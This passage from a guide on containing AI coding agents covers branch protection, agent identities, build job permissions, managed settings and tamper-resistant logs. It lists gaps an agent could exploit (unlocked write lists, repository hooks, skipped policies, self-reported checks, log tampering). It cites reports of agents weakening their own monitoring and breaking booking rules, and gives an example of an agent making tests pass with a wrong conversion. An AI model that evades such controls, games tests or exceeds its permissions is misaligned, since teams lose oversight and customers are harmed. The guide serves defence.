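| YoloFS, if the developer discards the session | 14 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Unchanged |
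| Yan's sandbox, if every command reported success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Planarian | 14 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| The script that rebuilds the test database | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Unchanged |

None of these methods undoes the push. Discarding the session in YoloFS would remove the commit from the laptop but leave it on the hosting service.

With only Git, Claude Code and the rebuild script, the developer could recover in this order:

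1. Stop the agent and copy the whole directory somewhere else, since a mistake during recovery could destroy more.

2. Run `git revert` with the bad commit's identifier. Git creates a new commit that reverses it, which restores all 14 tracked files. The developer then pushes the new commit.

3. Run `/rewind`, choose the prompt before the damage and restore only the code. This brings back two of the drafts. The 9 tracked files are already correct, so nothing happens to them.

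4. Compare the workspace with the last good commit, using `git diff` and that commit's identifier. The command should print nothing.

5. Tell the colleagues who share the test database, then rebuild it from the script.

The second step comes before the third because rewinding first would leave 9 files different from the latest commit, and Git would block the revert until the developer had dealt with them. Reverting the commit is also safer here than deleting it and force-pushing, because colleagues may already have fetched it. If the commit contained a password, replacing the password comes before everything else, because neither reverting nor deleting the commit makes it safe again.

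The developer has restored 17 of the 19 items. The third draft and `.env` are gone unless a backup or the editor's history has them. Committing the drafts and copying `.env` elsewhere beforehand would have made all 19 recoverable without experimental software. In a fresh worktree, the drafts and `.env` would not have been there for the scripts to overwrite.

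## Controlling what enters the shared codebase

Once a bad commit reaches the hosting service, cleaning up one laptop doesn't help colleagues who have already fetched it. The service can still keep the commit off the branch that everybody builds on. Its rules run on its own servers, so an agent can't weaken them by editing files on a laptop. To change them, the agent would need a credential with administrator rights.

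### From push to production

On GitHub, an account or access token can have read, write or administrator rights to a repository, with some levels in between. Suppose the dependency upgrade is on the branch `upgrade-db` and the team wants to merge it into the main branch. The table shows what GitHub can enforce at each step and what an agent with write access could still do.

| Step | What GitHub can enforce | What an agent with write access could still do |
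|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | Nothing, unless a rule matches the branch's name | Overwrite or delete colleagues' unprotected branches |
| Pull request | The main branch changes only through a pull request | Open one, or add commits to a colleague's |
| Automated checks | Chosen checks must pass before the merge | Report a check as passed, unless the team has tied it to one app |
| Human review | A set number of people must approve | Approve pull requests from other accounts, or dismiss a colleague's objection |
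| Merge | Every condition above | Merge once the conditions are met |
| Deployment | A listed person must approve the release | Nothing, if only the approved job receives the production credential |

Administrators can edit these rules, but users with only write access can't. The rules also don't apply to administrators by default, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. If three of the 20 developers are administrators and their agents use their tokens, those agents could push straight to the main branch.

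The rules also cover only the team's own repository, so they can't stop an agent from pushing the code to a public repository elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode looks for this mistake by checking whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted.

### Rules for the main branch

A protected branch blocks force pushes and deletion from the start, although private repositories get protected branches only on GitHub's paid plans. The team has to turn on everything else. These settings would suit a team whose agents write much of the code:

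- Require a pull request with at least one approval.
- Require approval from code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files.
- Dismiss old approvals when the pull request changes. Otherwise a colleague could approve at ten o'clock, the agent could push another commit at five past, and the team would merge code that nobody had read.
- Restrict who can dismiss a review. Without this setting, anyone with write access can remove an absent colleague's objection.
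- Require the tests to pass on a branch that includes the latest main branch, and name the app that has to report the result.
- Apply the rules to administrators too.

GitHub counts a skipped check as passed, so a person should review any change to the conditions under which the tests run. Only one protection rule applies to a branch at a time, and it can be hard to tell which one. GitHub offers rulesets as a newer alternative to these rules.

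Code owners are listed in a file called `CODEOWNERS`. For the upgrade, the relevant lines might be:

```
/package.json       @example/platform
/package-lock.json  @example/platform
/scripts/           @example/platform
/.github/           @example/platform
/CLAUDE.md          @example/platform
/.claude/           @example/platform
```

The first three lines cover the list of dependencies and the build scripts. The fourth covers the build jobs and, if the team keeps it in that directory, the `CODEOWNERS` file itself. The last two cover the agent's instructions and settings. GitHub advises requiring human review of these files because one changed instruction can affect many later sessions.

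### Separate identities for agents

If an agent pushes with a developer's token, GitHub treats its work as the developer's and gives it all the developer's rights. A separate identity, such as a GitHub App installed on one repository, lets the team grant less. For the upgrade, the agent needs permission to push code and open pull requests, but not to administer the repository or change workflow files, which GitHub grants separately.

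Podala Narasimha recommends giving every agent its own identity as well as the authority of the person it works for. The agent can then do only what both it and that person are allowed to do, and the log records both.

Giving an agent its own identity can weaken review, however. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so when a developer pushes an agent's work, a colleague has to approve it. If the agent opens the pull request under its own name, the developer who wrote the prompt counts as an independent reviewer and can approve it alone. The team could require two approvals for these pull requests, or keep the simpler rule that developers push by hand.

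### GitHub's hosted agent

GitHub runs an agent of its own, Copilot cloud agent, with much narrower rights than a developer's token would give it. These were its limits in GitHub's documentation of April 2026:

- Only people with write access can start it, and it never receives comments from anyone else.
- It can push to a single branch, either a new one whose name begins with `copilot/` or the branch of the pull request where somebody called it. It can't run `git push` itself.
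- It works in draft pull requests. It can't mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them.
- The person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request.
- Build jobs don't start on its changes until somebody with write access approves them.

Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* differs on one point, describing an agent that leaves its changes on a branch until a person decides whether to open a pull request. Either way, the agent can't merge its own work.

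The agent's commits list Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author. Copilot has also signed them since April (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), so they can enter branches that accept only signed commits. A signature shows who made the commit and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is correct.

A newer GitHub setting could undo much of this protection. It lets GitHub's AI reviewer give approvals that count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. If the team required one approval and turned this on everywhere, it could merge a local agent's change that no colleague had read. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) adds that administrators can also manage the reviewer's settings through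 GitHub's programming interface, which is another reason to keep their tokens away from agents.

### Limits for build jobs

When somebody opens a pull request, the hosting service usually starts a build job that installs the project's dependencies and runs its tests on a separate machine. The job runs the proposed code before anyone has reviewed it. If the job also holds a password for publishing packages or releasing to production, any test the agent has edited can use that password, and so can the set-up script of any library the agent has added.

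On GitHub, workflow files in `.github/workflows` define these jobs. A safe test job for the upgrade could look like this:

```yaml
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: npm ci --ignore-scripts
      - run: npm test
```

- `contents: read` gives the job a token that can read the repository but can't push, approve or merge.
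- `ubuntu-latest` runs the job on a fresh virtual machine at GitHub, which disappears afterwards.
- `persist-credentials: false` stops the checkout step from leaving the token where later steps could find it.
- `--ignore-scripts` installs the packages without running their set-up scripts.

The file passes no secrets to the job. The tests can use a disposable database on the same machine.

A pull request can change the workflow file as well as the code, and so give the workflow's jobs more access than the team intended. By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on its own agent's pull requests until a reviewer clicks "Approve and run workflows", and it tells reviewers to check the workflow directory with particular care first. A local agent that pushes with a developer's token may start the jobs at once. In that case, a developer can provide the same check by reading the agent's changes and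 pushing them by hand.

Deployment should be a separate job that runs only on the main branch. GitHub can attach the production credential to a named environment and withhold it until a listed person approves the job. The approver should be someone other than the developer who prompted the agent. The team should check that its GitHub plan includes this approval feature for private repositories.

Coding agents can also run inside build jobs. GitHub made this generally available in November as Agentic Workflows, which give the agent read-only access and leave writes to separate jobs with narrower permissions. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections don't cover custom jobs or write permissions that a team grants directly.

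### Who reviews agents' changes

These rules can require someone to approve the code, but they can't make that person read it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public GitHub projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. Differences between projects explain much of this. In projects where both agents and people contributed, 29% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's went without review. Many of the reviews came only from AI tools. By the study's counts, at least one person reviewed about 30% of agents' pull requests in those projects and 31% of people's.

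Review of agents' work has since become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for people's pull requests.

The best evidence on review load comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

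| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Neither reverts nor follow-up fixes became more common. That is reassuring about sudden failures, but He et al. point out that both measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so its experience may not be typical.

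Believing that an AI wrote the code seems to change reviewers' behaviour only slightly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for complex passages, but their eye movements didn't suggest they read it more closely. The experiment didn't measure how many defects they found.

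### What tests and reviewers miss

Passing the tests is weak evidence that an agent's change is ready to merge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had experienced maintainers review agents' solutions to real programming issues. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the rejection rate is probably lower for current agents in a normal review.

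AI reviewers catch some of what the tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the project's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a check against the official fix. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Opus 5.5 at high effort did best but still accepted 45% of the wrong patches, while Haiku 5.5 at low effort accepted 78%. Across all settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct patches.

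Shen and colleagues report that 18.6% of the patches that pass the ordinary benchmark tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, about 19 of every 100 passing patches would be wrong, and the best reviewer would let through 8 or 9 of them. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. A review by Opus cost about 9 cents on average, so it's a worthwhile extra check, but it shouldn't replace a colleague's approval.

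A reviewer from the same model family as the agent might share its blind spots. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises this possibility, but its data couldn't test it.

Some faults appear only after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared merged pull requests by agents and people in popular open-source projects during the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the agents' changes and 2.3% of the people's changes needed a fix that the researchers could confirm. Within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). These agents are now more than a year old, and the count leaves out faults that nobody noticed within a month.

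### Reviewing the dependency upgrade

The upgrade may change one line in `package.json` and hundreds in `package-lock.json`. This lock file records the exact version, download address and cryptographic hash of every package, including those that the new library itself needs. Few people will read it line by line, and GitHub normally collapses it in the list of changes. The team could handle the pull request like this:

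1. The developer reads the changes, pushes `upgrade-db` by hand and opens the pull request. The agent's changes to tests are in a separate commit.

2. The test job installs the packages with `npm ci`, which uses exactly the versions in the lock file and fails if that file disagrees with `package.json`.

3. A code owner looks through the lock file for package names that nobody expected and for download addresses outside the registry or the team's mirror. A matching hash means that everybody gets the same file, but a malicious package has a valid hash too.

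4. The code owner reads every changed build script in full. If a package can't work without its set-up script, the team approves that one script instead of removing `--ignore-scripts`.

5. A colleague reviews the application code, then runs the old tests against it. If one fails, the developer has to explain why the expected result should change. An agent that edits both the code and its test can make the two agree on a wrong answer.

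6. After the merge, a second person approves the deployment. Any change to the production database's structure gets its own approval and a fresh backup.

Checking new packages against a list of known threats also helps. GitHub's hosted agent does this automatically for malware and serious vulnerabilities, but a local agent's pull request needs a separate check. Neither check will catch a package that was compromised too recently to be on the list.

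### A fault that everybody approves

Suppose the old library returned prices as exact decimal numbers and the new one returns them as text. Several tests fail, and the agent gets them to pass by converting the text to floating-point numbers, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. The totals are still right for the small invoices in the tests, but they are a cent too high on some large invoices.

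The containment layers don't block this faulty change because the agent stays within its permissions. It edits files in its workspace, contacts only the package registry and uses only the test database. The tests pass, a colleague approves the code, and the deployment job uses the production credential as the team intended.

Faults like this are hard to find because the code looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the rule it breaks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted five such bugs, including an insurance calculation that divided by 365 days when the industry convention was to use the actual number. AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all five, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model did the review. Five bugs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result supports writing such rules as tests. One test with a very large invoice might have caught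 the fault in the earlier example.

If a customer complains after nine days, the team can revert the commit in a minute, but the revert corrects only future invoices. Customers have already received incorrect invoices, some have paid, and the accounts contain the wrong totals. Somebody has to find every affected invoice, recalculate it and write to the customer. A backup from before the release wouldn't help much, because restoring it would also erase nine days of legitimate orders.

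The team can limit the damage by releasing the upgrade to a few customers first, and by calculating each invoice with both versions for a week and comparing the totals before sending anything. It should also record which version produced each invoice, so that somebody can find the wrong ones later.

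## Setting and enforcing one policy across a team

If one developer on a team of 20 turns off the sandbox to get a test running, an agent on that laptop can damage systems the whole team shares, even if the other 19 keep their sandboxes on. Coding agents therefore support managed settings, which an administrator deploys to every machine and which users and repositories can't override. These settings have gaps that differ between products.

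### How Claude Code combines settings

Claude Code reads settings from five levels. When two levels set the same single value, such as whether the sandbox is on, the higher level normally wins. Anthropic documented this order in October 2026, from highest to lowest:

1. Managed settings from the administrator.
2. Settings that the developer passes on the command line, for one session.
3. The developer's personal settings for one project, in `.claude/settings.local.json`.
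4. The project's shared settings, in `.claude/settings.json`, which arrive with the repository.
5. The developer's personal settings for every project, in `~/.claude/settings.json`.

A repository's settings override a developer's personal settings, but a stricter value from a lower-priority level still applies for a few security settings. For example, since version 2.1.285, if a developer's personal settings forbid retries outside the sandbox, those retries stay forbidden even if the repository allows them.

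Lists work differently, because Claude Code combines the entries from all levels. Suppose three people add to `allowWrite`, the list of extra directories where sandboxed commands can write:

| Who adds the entry | Directory |
|---|---|
| Administrator, in managed settings | `/opt/company-tools` |
| A colleague, in the repository's settings | `/tmp/build` |
| The developer, in personal settings | `~/.kube` |

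Sandboxed commands can then write to all three directories and the workspace. Anthropic used the first and last as its own example in May 2026, and described the merging as a convenience because nobody has to copy the administrator's list to extend it. But the developer's entry needs no approval and applies in every project on that laptop. `~/.kube` holds the settings `kubectl` uses to reach clusters, so an agent that can write there could change which cluster the developer's next `kubectl` command affects.

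An administrator can lock some of these lists. `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` makes Claude Code ignore all exceptions to the read restrictions except the administrator's, and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` does the same for network destinations. As of October, Anthropic offered no such lock for `allowWrite` or for the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. If managed settings forbid retries outside the sandbox, Claude Code ignores a repository's entries in both lists, but the developer's own entries still apply.

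The administrator can protect particular directories with `denyWrite`. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, it blocks writes to a path even inside an otherwise writable directory. To limit writing everywhere else, the team has to run the whole harness in a container or virtual machine, where the mounts determine which directories are writable regardless of the developer's settings.

Permission rules are easier to enforce. The University of Vermont points out that users can't re-allow anything a managed rule denies.

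### Requirements and defaults in Codex

Codex has two kinds of administrator settings. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as it stood in June 2026, users can't override requirements, whereas managed defaults only set the values with which each session starts. They go in separate files:

```toml
# requirements.toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]

# managed_config.toml
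[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = false
```

The requirement prevents anyone from running Codex without its sandbox. If a developer asks for full access, Codex uses a permitted mode instead and notifies them.

The default makes Codex start every session with network access off, even if the developer passes a different value on the command line. The developer can still turn it on during the session, so the default helps when someone forgets to turn it off but doesn't stop a developer in a hurry from turning it on. To enforce its list of permitted domains, the team has to put the list in the requirements.

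The one exception is that Codex, for compatibility with older versions, treats `approval_policy` and `sandbox_mode` as requirements even when they are set in the defaults file. An administrator who meant only to suggest a sandbox mode would therefore forbid all the others.

Requirements can also forbid commands or make them subject to approval, but an administrator can't use requirements to pre-approve a command for everyone. When these rules overlap with a developer's own, the most restrictive rule applies.

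### Settings that arrive with a repository

With shared project settings, a new developer gets the team's rules by cloning the repository. But developers also clone strangers' repositories, and settings can do more than restrict the agent. For example, they can define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session.

Anthropic received several reports of flaws in this area between mid-2025 and January 2026. In three of them, Claude Code processed material from a repository before the developer had answered the prompt "Do you trust this folder?". In the most direct case, a hook supplied by the repository could run as soon as someone opened the folder, even just to review a pull request. Permission rules and approval prompts could not stop it, because the harness ran the command at start-up, before the model had done anything.

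Anthropic fixed all three by waiting to read or execute a project's settings until the developer accepts the prompt. It advises others who build such tools to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

Claude Code now handles a repository's settings according to the harm they could do. Rules that deny an action or require approval apply immediately, since they can only tighten the limits. Extra directories, most environment variables and rules that allow actions take effect only after the developer trusts the folder. Some settings, such as the choice of auto mode, never take effect from a repository.

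A developer who clones an unfamiliar library to investigate a failing upgrade should therefore read its `.claude` directory before accepting the prompt. Accepting grants trust to the folder, so a harmful setting added in a later update would presumably take effect without a new prompt. In the team's own repository, the code owner's review of `.claude/` covers that risk.

### Policies that don't take effect

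An administrator can deliver managed settings to Claude Code from Anthropic's web console, through the software a company uses to configure its laptops, or as a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the others, according to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*.

Suppose the team's file forbids reading `.env`, and a colleague later sets a default model in the console. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code skips the file and drops its `.env` rule without a warning. The `/status` command lists the skipped sources. An administrator can set Claude Code to merge all sources instead. Codex merges its sources by default, and lower-ranked sources fill in whatever the higher-ranked ones leave unset.

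Mistakes in a managed policy also have uneven effects. Soldani checked them against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, for version 2.1.322:

| Mistake | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The policy file isn't valid JSON | Refuses to start |
| The developer's account isn't allowed to read the file, and no other source supplies a policy | Starts without the policy |
| The list of permitted MCP servers is invalid | Blocks every server that a user adds |
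| The list of forbidden MCP servers is invalid | Blocks none of them |
| `failIfUnavailable` has an invalid value | Ignores the setting |

An administrator could easily make the second mistake by copying the file to 20 laptops with overly strict file permissions. The last row is also awkward, because `failIfUnavailable` is supposed to make Claude Code fail closed. Anthropic chose the behaviour in that row so that a typo couldn't stop work across a whole company.

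In the first version of the handbook, Soldani made a different kind of mistake by recommending `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` without supplying a list of permitted MCP servers. The setting makes Claude Code follow only the administrator's list. If there is no list, Claude Code loads every server that isn't explicitly forbidden, so the policy restricted nothing.

A network failure can also leave a session without its policy. If Codex has no valid saved copy of the cloud requirements and can't download them, it continues without them. The team can put the same requirements in a file on each laptop, which applies even if the download fails. Claude Code doesn't normally wait for the console's settings, but `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes it exit if it can't fetch them.

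Some sessions never read the policy file on the developer's laptop. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud receive managed settings only from the web console, but Claude Cowork never fetches them from there. Neither product's policy covers a developer's OpenCode sessions. Developers with administrator rights on their laptops can also edit the policy file, so the configuration software should restore it regularly.

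### Two published deployments

In May 2026, OpenAI described how it runs Codex internally. The company combines cloud requirements, macOS device settings and local requirements files, so it can try different configurations with different teams while keeping a common baseline. The same rules apply in the desktop app, the command line and code editors.

OpenAI's requirements rule out running Codex without a sandbox and limit web search to OpenAI's stored copies of pages. OpenAI also requires staff to log in through its company workspace, so they can't run Codex under a personal account, where the company's rules and logging wouldn't apply.

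OpenAI's security team uses Codex's logs to investigate alerts. When the monitoring software on a laptop reports something unusual, it can show that a process started or a file changed, but not why. A second AI agent reads the original request, the tool calls, the approval decisions, the results and any blocked connections. It suggests whether Codex behaved as expected, made an honest mistake or caused a real incident, and the security team reviews its analysis. OpenAI doesn't report how often the second agent is right or how many incidents the system has prevented, so the account is more useful as a template than as evidence that the system works.

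A single default for a whole company is easier to check than separate rules for each employee. According to Anthropic, Garner Health used managed settings to make Claude Code's auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and it no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands.

The example comes from Anthropic's announcement of auto mode, which doesn't mention whether Garner Health also requires the sandbox and gives no incident figures for it. A default mode determines only how a session starts, so an administrator has to separately disable the mode that bypasses prompts to stop developers from switching to it.

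### What the six cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six national agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and covers all kinds of agents.

Their main advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should also consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

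The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security rules instead of creating a separate discipline. This means giving each agent only the rights it needs and keeping agents' environments apart. They warn against sharing one key among several agents and against checking permissions only at start-up, since an approval can remain in force after the reason for it has gone. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, adds that organisations should start with lower-risk tasks and expand gradually. Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance* also lists human oversight and adversarial testing among the recommendations.

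In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates can write almost anywhere on the company's machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, destroying evidence that an investigator might need.

Three months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a real case to illustrate the same kind of risk. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

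Taken literally, "low-risk and non-sensitive" would rule out many ordinary uses of coding agents, because a company's source code is usually confidential. The team of 20 can still follow the advice on access. The upgrade is a reasonable task for an agent if the agent can't reach production and people review the result. Letting an agent migrate the production database directly would go against the guidance, even if the agent asked for approval first.

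### Logs beyond the agent's reach

A log lets the team find out what an agent did after the session has ended. For a coding agent, it should record four things:

- **The prompt.** Without it, nobody can tell whether the agent went beyond the user's request.
- **The approval decision.** The log should show whether a person, a rule or an automatic check allowed the call.
- **The tool result.** A command that failed may have changed nothing, while one that succeeded may need undoing.
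- **Denied connections.** An unexpected destination may be the first sign of a compromised package or a planted instruction.

Codex can export all of these through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs to a collector, a program that receives and stores them. Claude Code exports similar records of prompts, decisions and results, and labels everything that happens in response to one prompt with the same identifier. An investigator can therefore trace a deleted file back to the prompt that led to its deletion. Claude Code also records changes of permission mode, which would show whether somebody had switched from manual approval to auto mode just before an incident.

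For a fuller record of Claude Code's network traffic, the team can route sandboxed commands through its own proxy. If this proxy replaces the built-in one, it has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's own domain lists no longer apply. If it sits behind the built-in proxy, Claude Code still applies its lists, but the team's proxy never receives the connections that Claude Code blocks.

The harness records which command it ran, but not necessarily everything the command did. If a test script empties a database table, the harness's log may contain only `npm test`. The database's own log would show the deletion, so the team has to keep both logs and synchronize the two systems' clocks.

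Claude Code also saves transcripts on the laptop for 30 days by default. These help with everyday questions, but an agent running with the developer's full access could change or delete them. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring in two recent cases. The main copy of the log should therefore be in a separate account where laptops can add records but can't change or delete them.

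Claude Code has some protection against tampering with its log export. A repository can't turn logging on or redirect it, and since version 2.1.217 a collector address in managed settings overrides the developer's own. Claude Code also doesn't pass its logging variables to the commands it starts. OpenAI's sample configuration sends Codex's logs to a program on the same machine. A team that copies this configuration has to forward the records quickly, before anything on the laptop can interfere with them.

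Neither harness replaces a person who watches for trouble. Claude Code only sends events, so the team needs other software to raise alerts. One useful alert would flag any laptop that sends no records even though developers are using an agent on it.

### Privacy and retention

Prompts can contain passwords, customer records and developers' remarks about colleagues, and the logs usually include email addresses. By default, Claude Code omits the text of prompts, responses and tool output from its logs. OpenAI's documentation advises companies to keep prompt text out of Codex's logs unless their policy explicitly allows storing it, but OpenAI logs prompts in its own deployment.

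For the team of 20, the prompt text seems worth keeping because overeager actions are hard to judge without it. The team could store it for 30 days, let only two people read it, and open it only to investigate an incident. Before logging starts, developers should know these rules and know that nobody will use the logs to measure their performance. If the team leaves prompt text out, it can still record approvals and tool names.

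The type of account a developer uses also affects privacy. Soldani reports that Anthropic normally keeps data from Team and Enterprise accounts for 30 days, but keeps data from personal accounts for five years if the user allows Anthropic to use it to improve its models. A developer who logs in with a personal account could therefore put the company's code under those terms.

An administrator can use `forceLoginOrgUUID` to require users to log in to the company's organisation. The setting checks ordinary Claude logins but not every kind of credential, so Soldani recommends also restricting which providers Claude Code can use.

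### Exceptions and shared agents

Any strict policy will need exceptions. For example, a developer debugging a payment service might need access to one more domain. If the only way to get it is to switch off the network rules, somebody will eventually do that.

Each exception should have a reason, an owner and an end date. In Claude Code, the administrator can put it in a separate file in the `managed-settings.d` directory on that developer's laptop, with a name such as `50-payments-until-2026-12-18.json`. Claude Code ignores the date in the name, so the exception lasts until somebody deletes the file. Claude Code adds the file's list entries to the main policy, but if a setting holds a single value, the value in a later file replaces the earlier one. These files need careful review because such a replacement could switch off a lock for everything.

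If a developer belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first matching group's rules and doesn't fill in missing settings from the others. An exception for one group therefore has to repeat the full policy. For example, if the "payments" group comes before "developers" and its rules contain only an extra domain, members of both groups lose any sandbox requirement that exists only in the "developers" rules.

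Responsibility for an agent's actions is less clear when several people give it instructions, for instance in a chat channel, than when one developer runs it on one laptop. In channel sessions with Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that people call by tagging it, Claude acts under the organisation's shared identity. The user fields in Claude Code's logs don't show who made the request, so an investigator who finds a deleted branch might learn only that "Claude" deleted it.

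Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suggests the answer may combine the two. For every action by a shared agent, a team should be able to identify the owner, who is responsible for what the agent can reach, the person who made the request, who is responsible for its wording, and the reviewer, who is responsible for approving the result. If the team can't tell from the log who made a request, the agent should have only the permissions the team would give everyone in the channel.

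### The policy for the team of 20

The team's full policy fits on one page:

- **Place.** Agents run in the development container when they install packages or test against a database, and in the kernel sandbox on the laptop for other work. An obscure library goes into a virtual machine with a private clone.
- **Credentials.** No machine where agents run holds a production credential. Agents get test credentials only.
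- **Network.** Agents can reach the model, an internal mirror of the package registry and the log collector. Each container has its own disposable test database.
- **Approval.** Auto mode checks most actions. A person approves every push.
- **Version control.** Each task has its own branch, and the agent commits after each step that works. The developer pushes by hand, and the main branch accepts only reviewed changes.
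- **Production.** A second person approves each release. Backups are in an account that no developer's laptop can reach.
- **Logs.** Harness, network and database logs go to a separate account for 30 days.
- **Exceptions.** Each one has an owner and an end date, and the team reviews the list every month.

On the laptops, the main part of Claude Code's managed settings would look like this:

```json
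{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/app/.env)", "Bash(git push --force *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
  "allowManagedHooksOnly": true,
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [],
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
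    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/app"],
      "allowManagedReadPathsOnly": true
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["packages.example.com"],
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true
    }
  }
}
```

- `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from everyone else, including broad ones such as `Bash(node *)`. It also ignores other people's deny rules, so the administrator has to copy any useful ones from the repository into this file.
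- `allowManagedHooksOnly` blocks hooks from repositories and users. It also disables Claude Code's `/goal` command, which some developers may miss.
- The empty `allowedMcpServers` list blocks every MCP server that a user adds. The team can add approved servers one at a time.
- `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` stops developers from reopening parts of their home directory, so the administrator has to add the path of any tool they need there.

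The container image contains a copy of this file with adjusted paths and the sandbox turned off. The container and its firewall provide the boundary there, and the database driver wouldn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox.

### Ten actions under the policy

The table assumes that Claude Code is doing the dependency upgrade in the development container and that the policy has loaded correctly.

| Action | What stops it | What can undo it | What records it | What remains |
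|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | Nothing, since this is the agent's job | A commit or checkpoint | Git and the harness log | A wrong edit that tests and reviewers miss |
| Empty a table in the test database | Nothing, since the data is disposable | The script that rebuilds the database | The database log | A few minutes of lost work |
| Overwrite `.env` in the workspace | Possibly auto mode | A copy outside the workspace | The harness log, if a tool call names the file | Settings newer than the copy |
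| Loosen the repository's agent settings | Managed locks make most such changes ineffective; a code owner can reject the rest | Git | Git and the pull request | Settings that the administrator hasn't locked |
| Add a command to the laptop's `~/.bashrc` | The container, which doesn't mount the home directory | A backup of the laptop | The harness log, if a tool call names the file | A changed project script that somebody later runs on the laptop |
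| Run a malicious set-up script | Nothing reliable, but the container limits the damage | A new container, plus Git for the mounted files | The lock file and the harness log | Theft of the harness's login from the container |
| Force-push over the main branch | The missing push credential and the protected branch | A colleague's copy of the commits | The hosting service's log | Administrators' tokens, if the branch rules exempt them |
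| Send code to an unlisted website | The firewall | Nothing | The firewall log, if someone has turned it on | Destinations that the team allowed for an earlier task |
| Send code out through a permitted service | The mirror refuses uploads, but other permitted services may accept data | Nothing; replacing leaked passwords limits the harm | Connection logs, usually without the content | A leak that looks like normal traffic |
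| Drop a production table | The missing credential and the firewall | A backup in the separate account | The production database's log | Records newer than the backup, and a harmful migration that people approve |

The policy allows the first two actions because they are easy to undo. Its weakest point is the permitted service, where the team relies on a short list of destinations and on keeping secrets out of the container.

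To reach the production table, the agent would need a credential and a network route, and the policy withholds both. One careless exception could give it both, for example by letting the container contact an MCP server that holds the production password. Anyone reviewing an exception should therefore ask which rows of the table in this section it would change.

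## Testing the containment and measuring its cost

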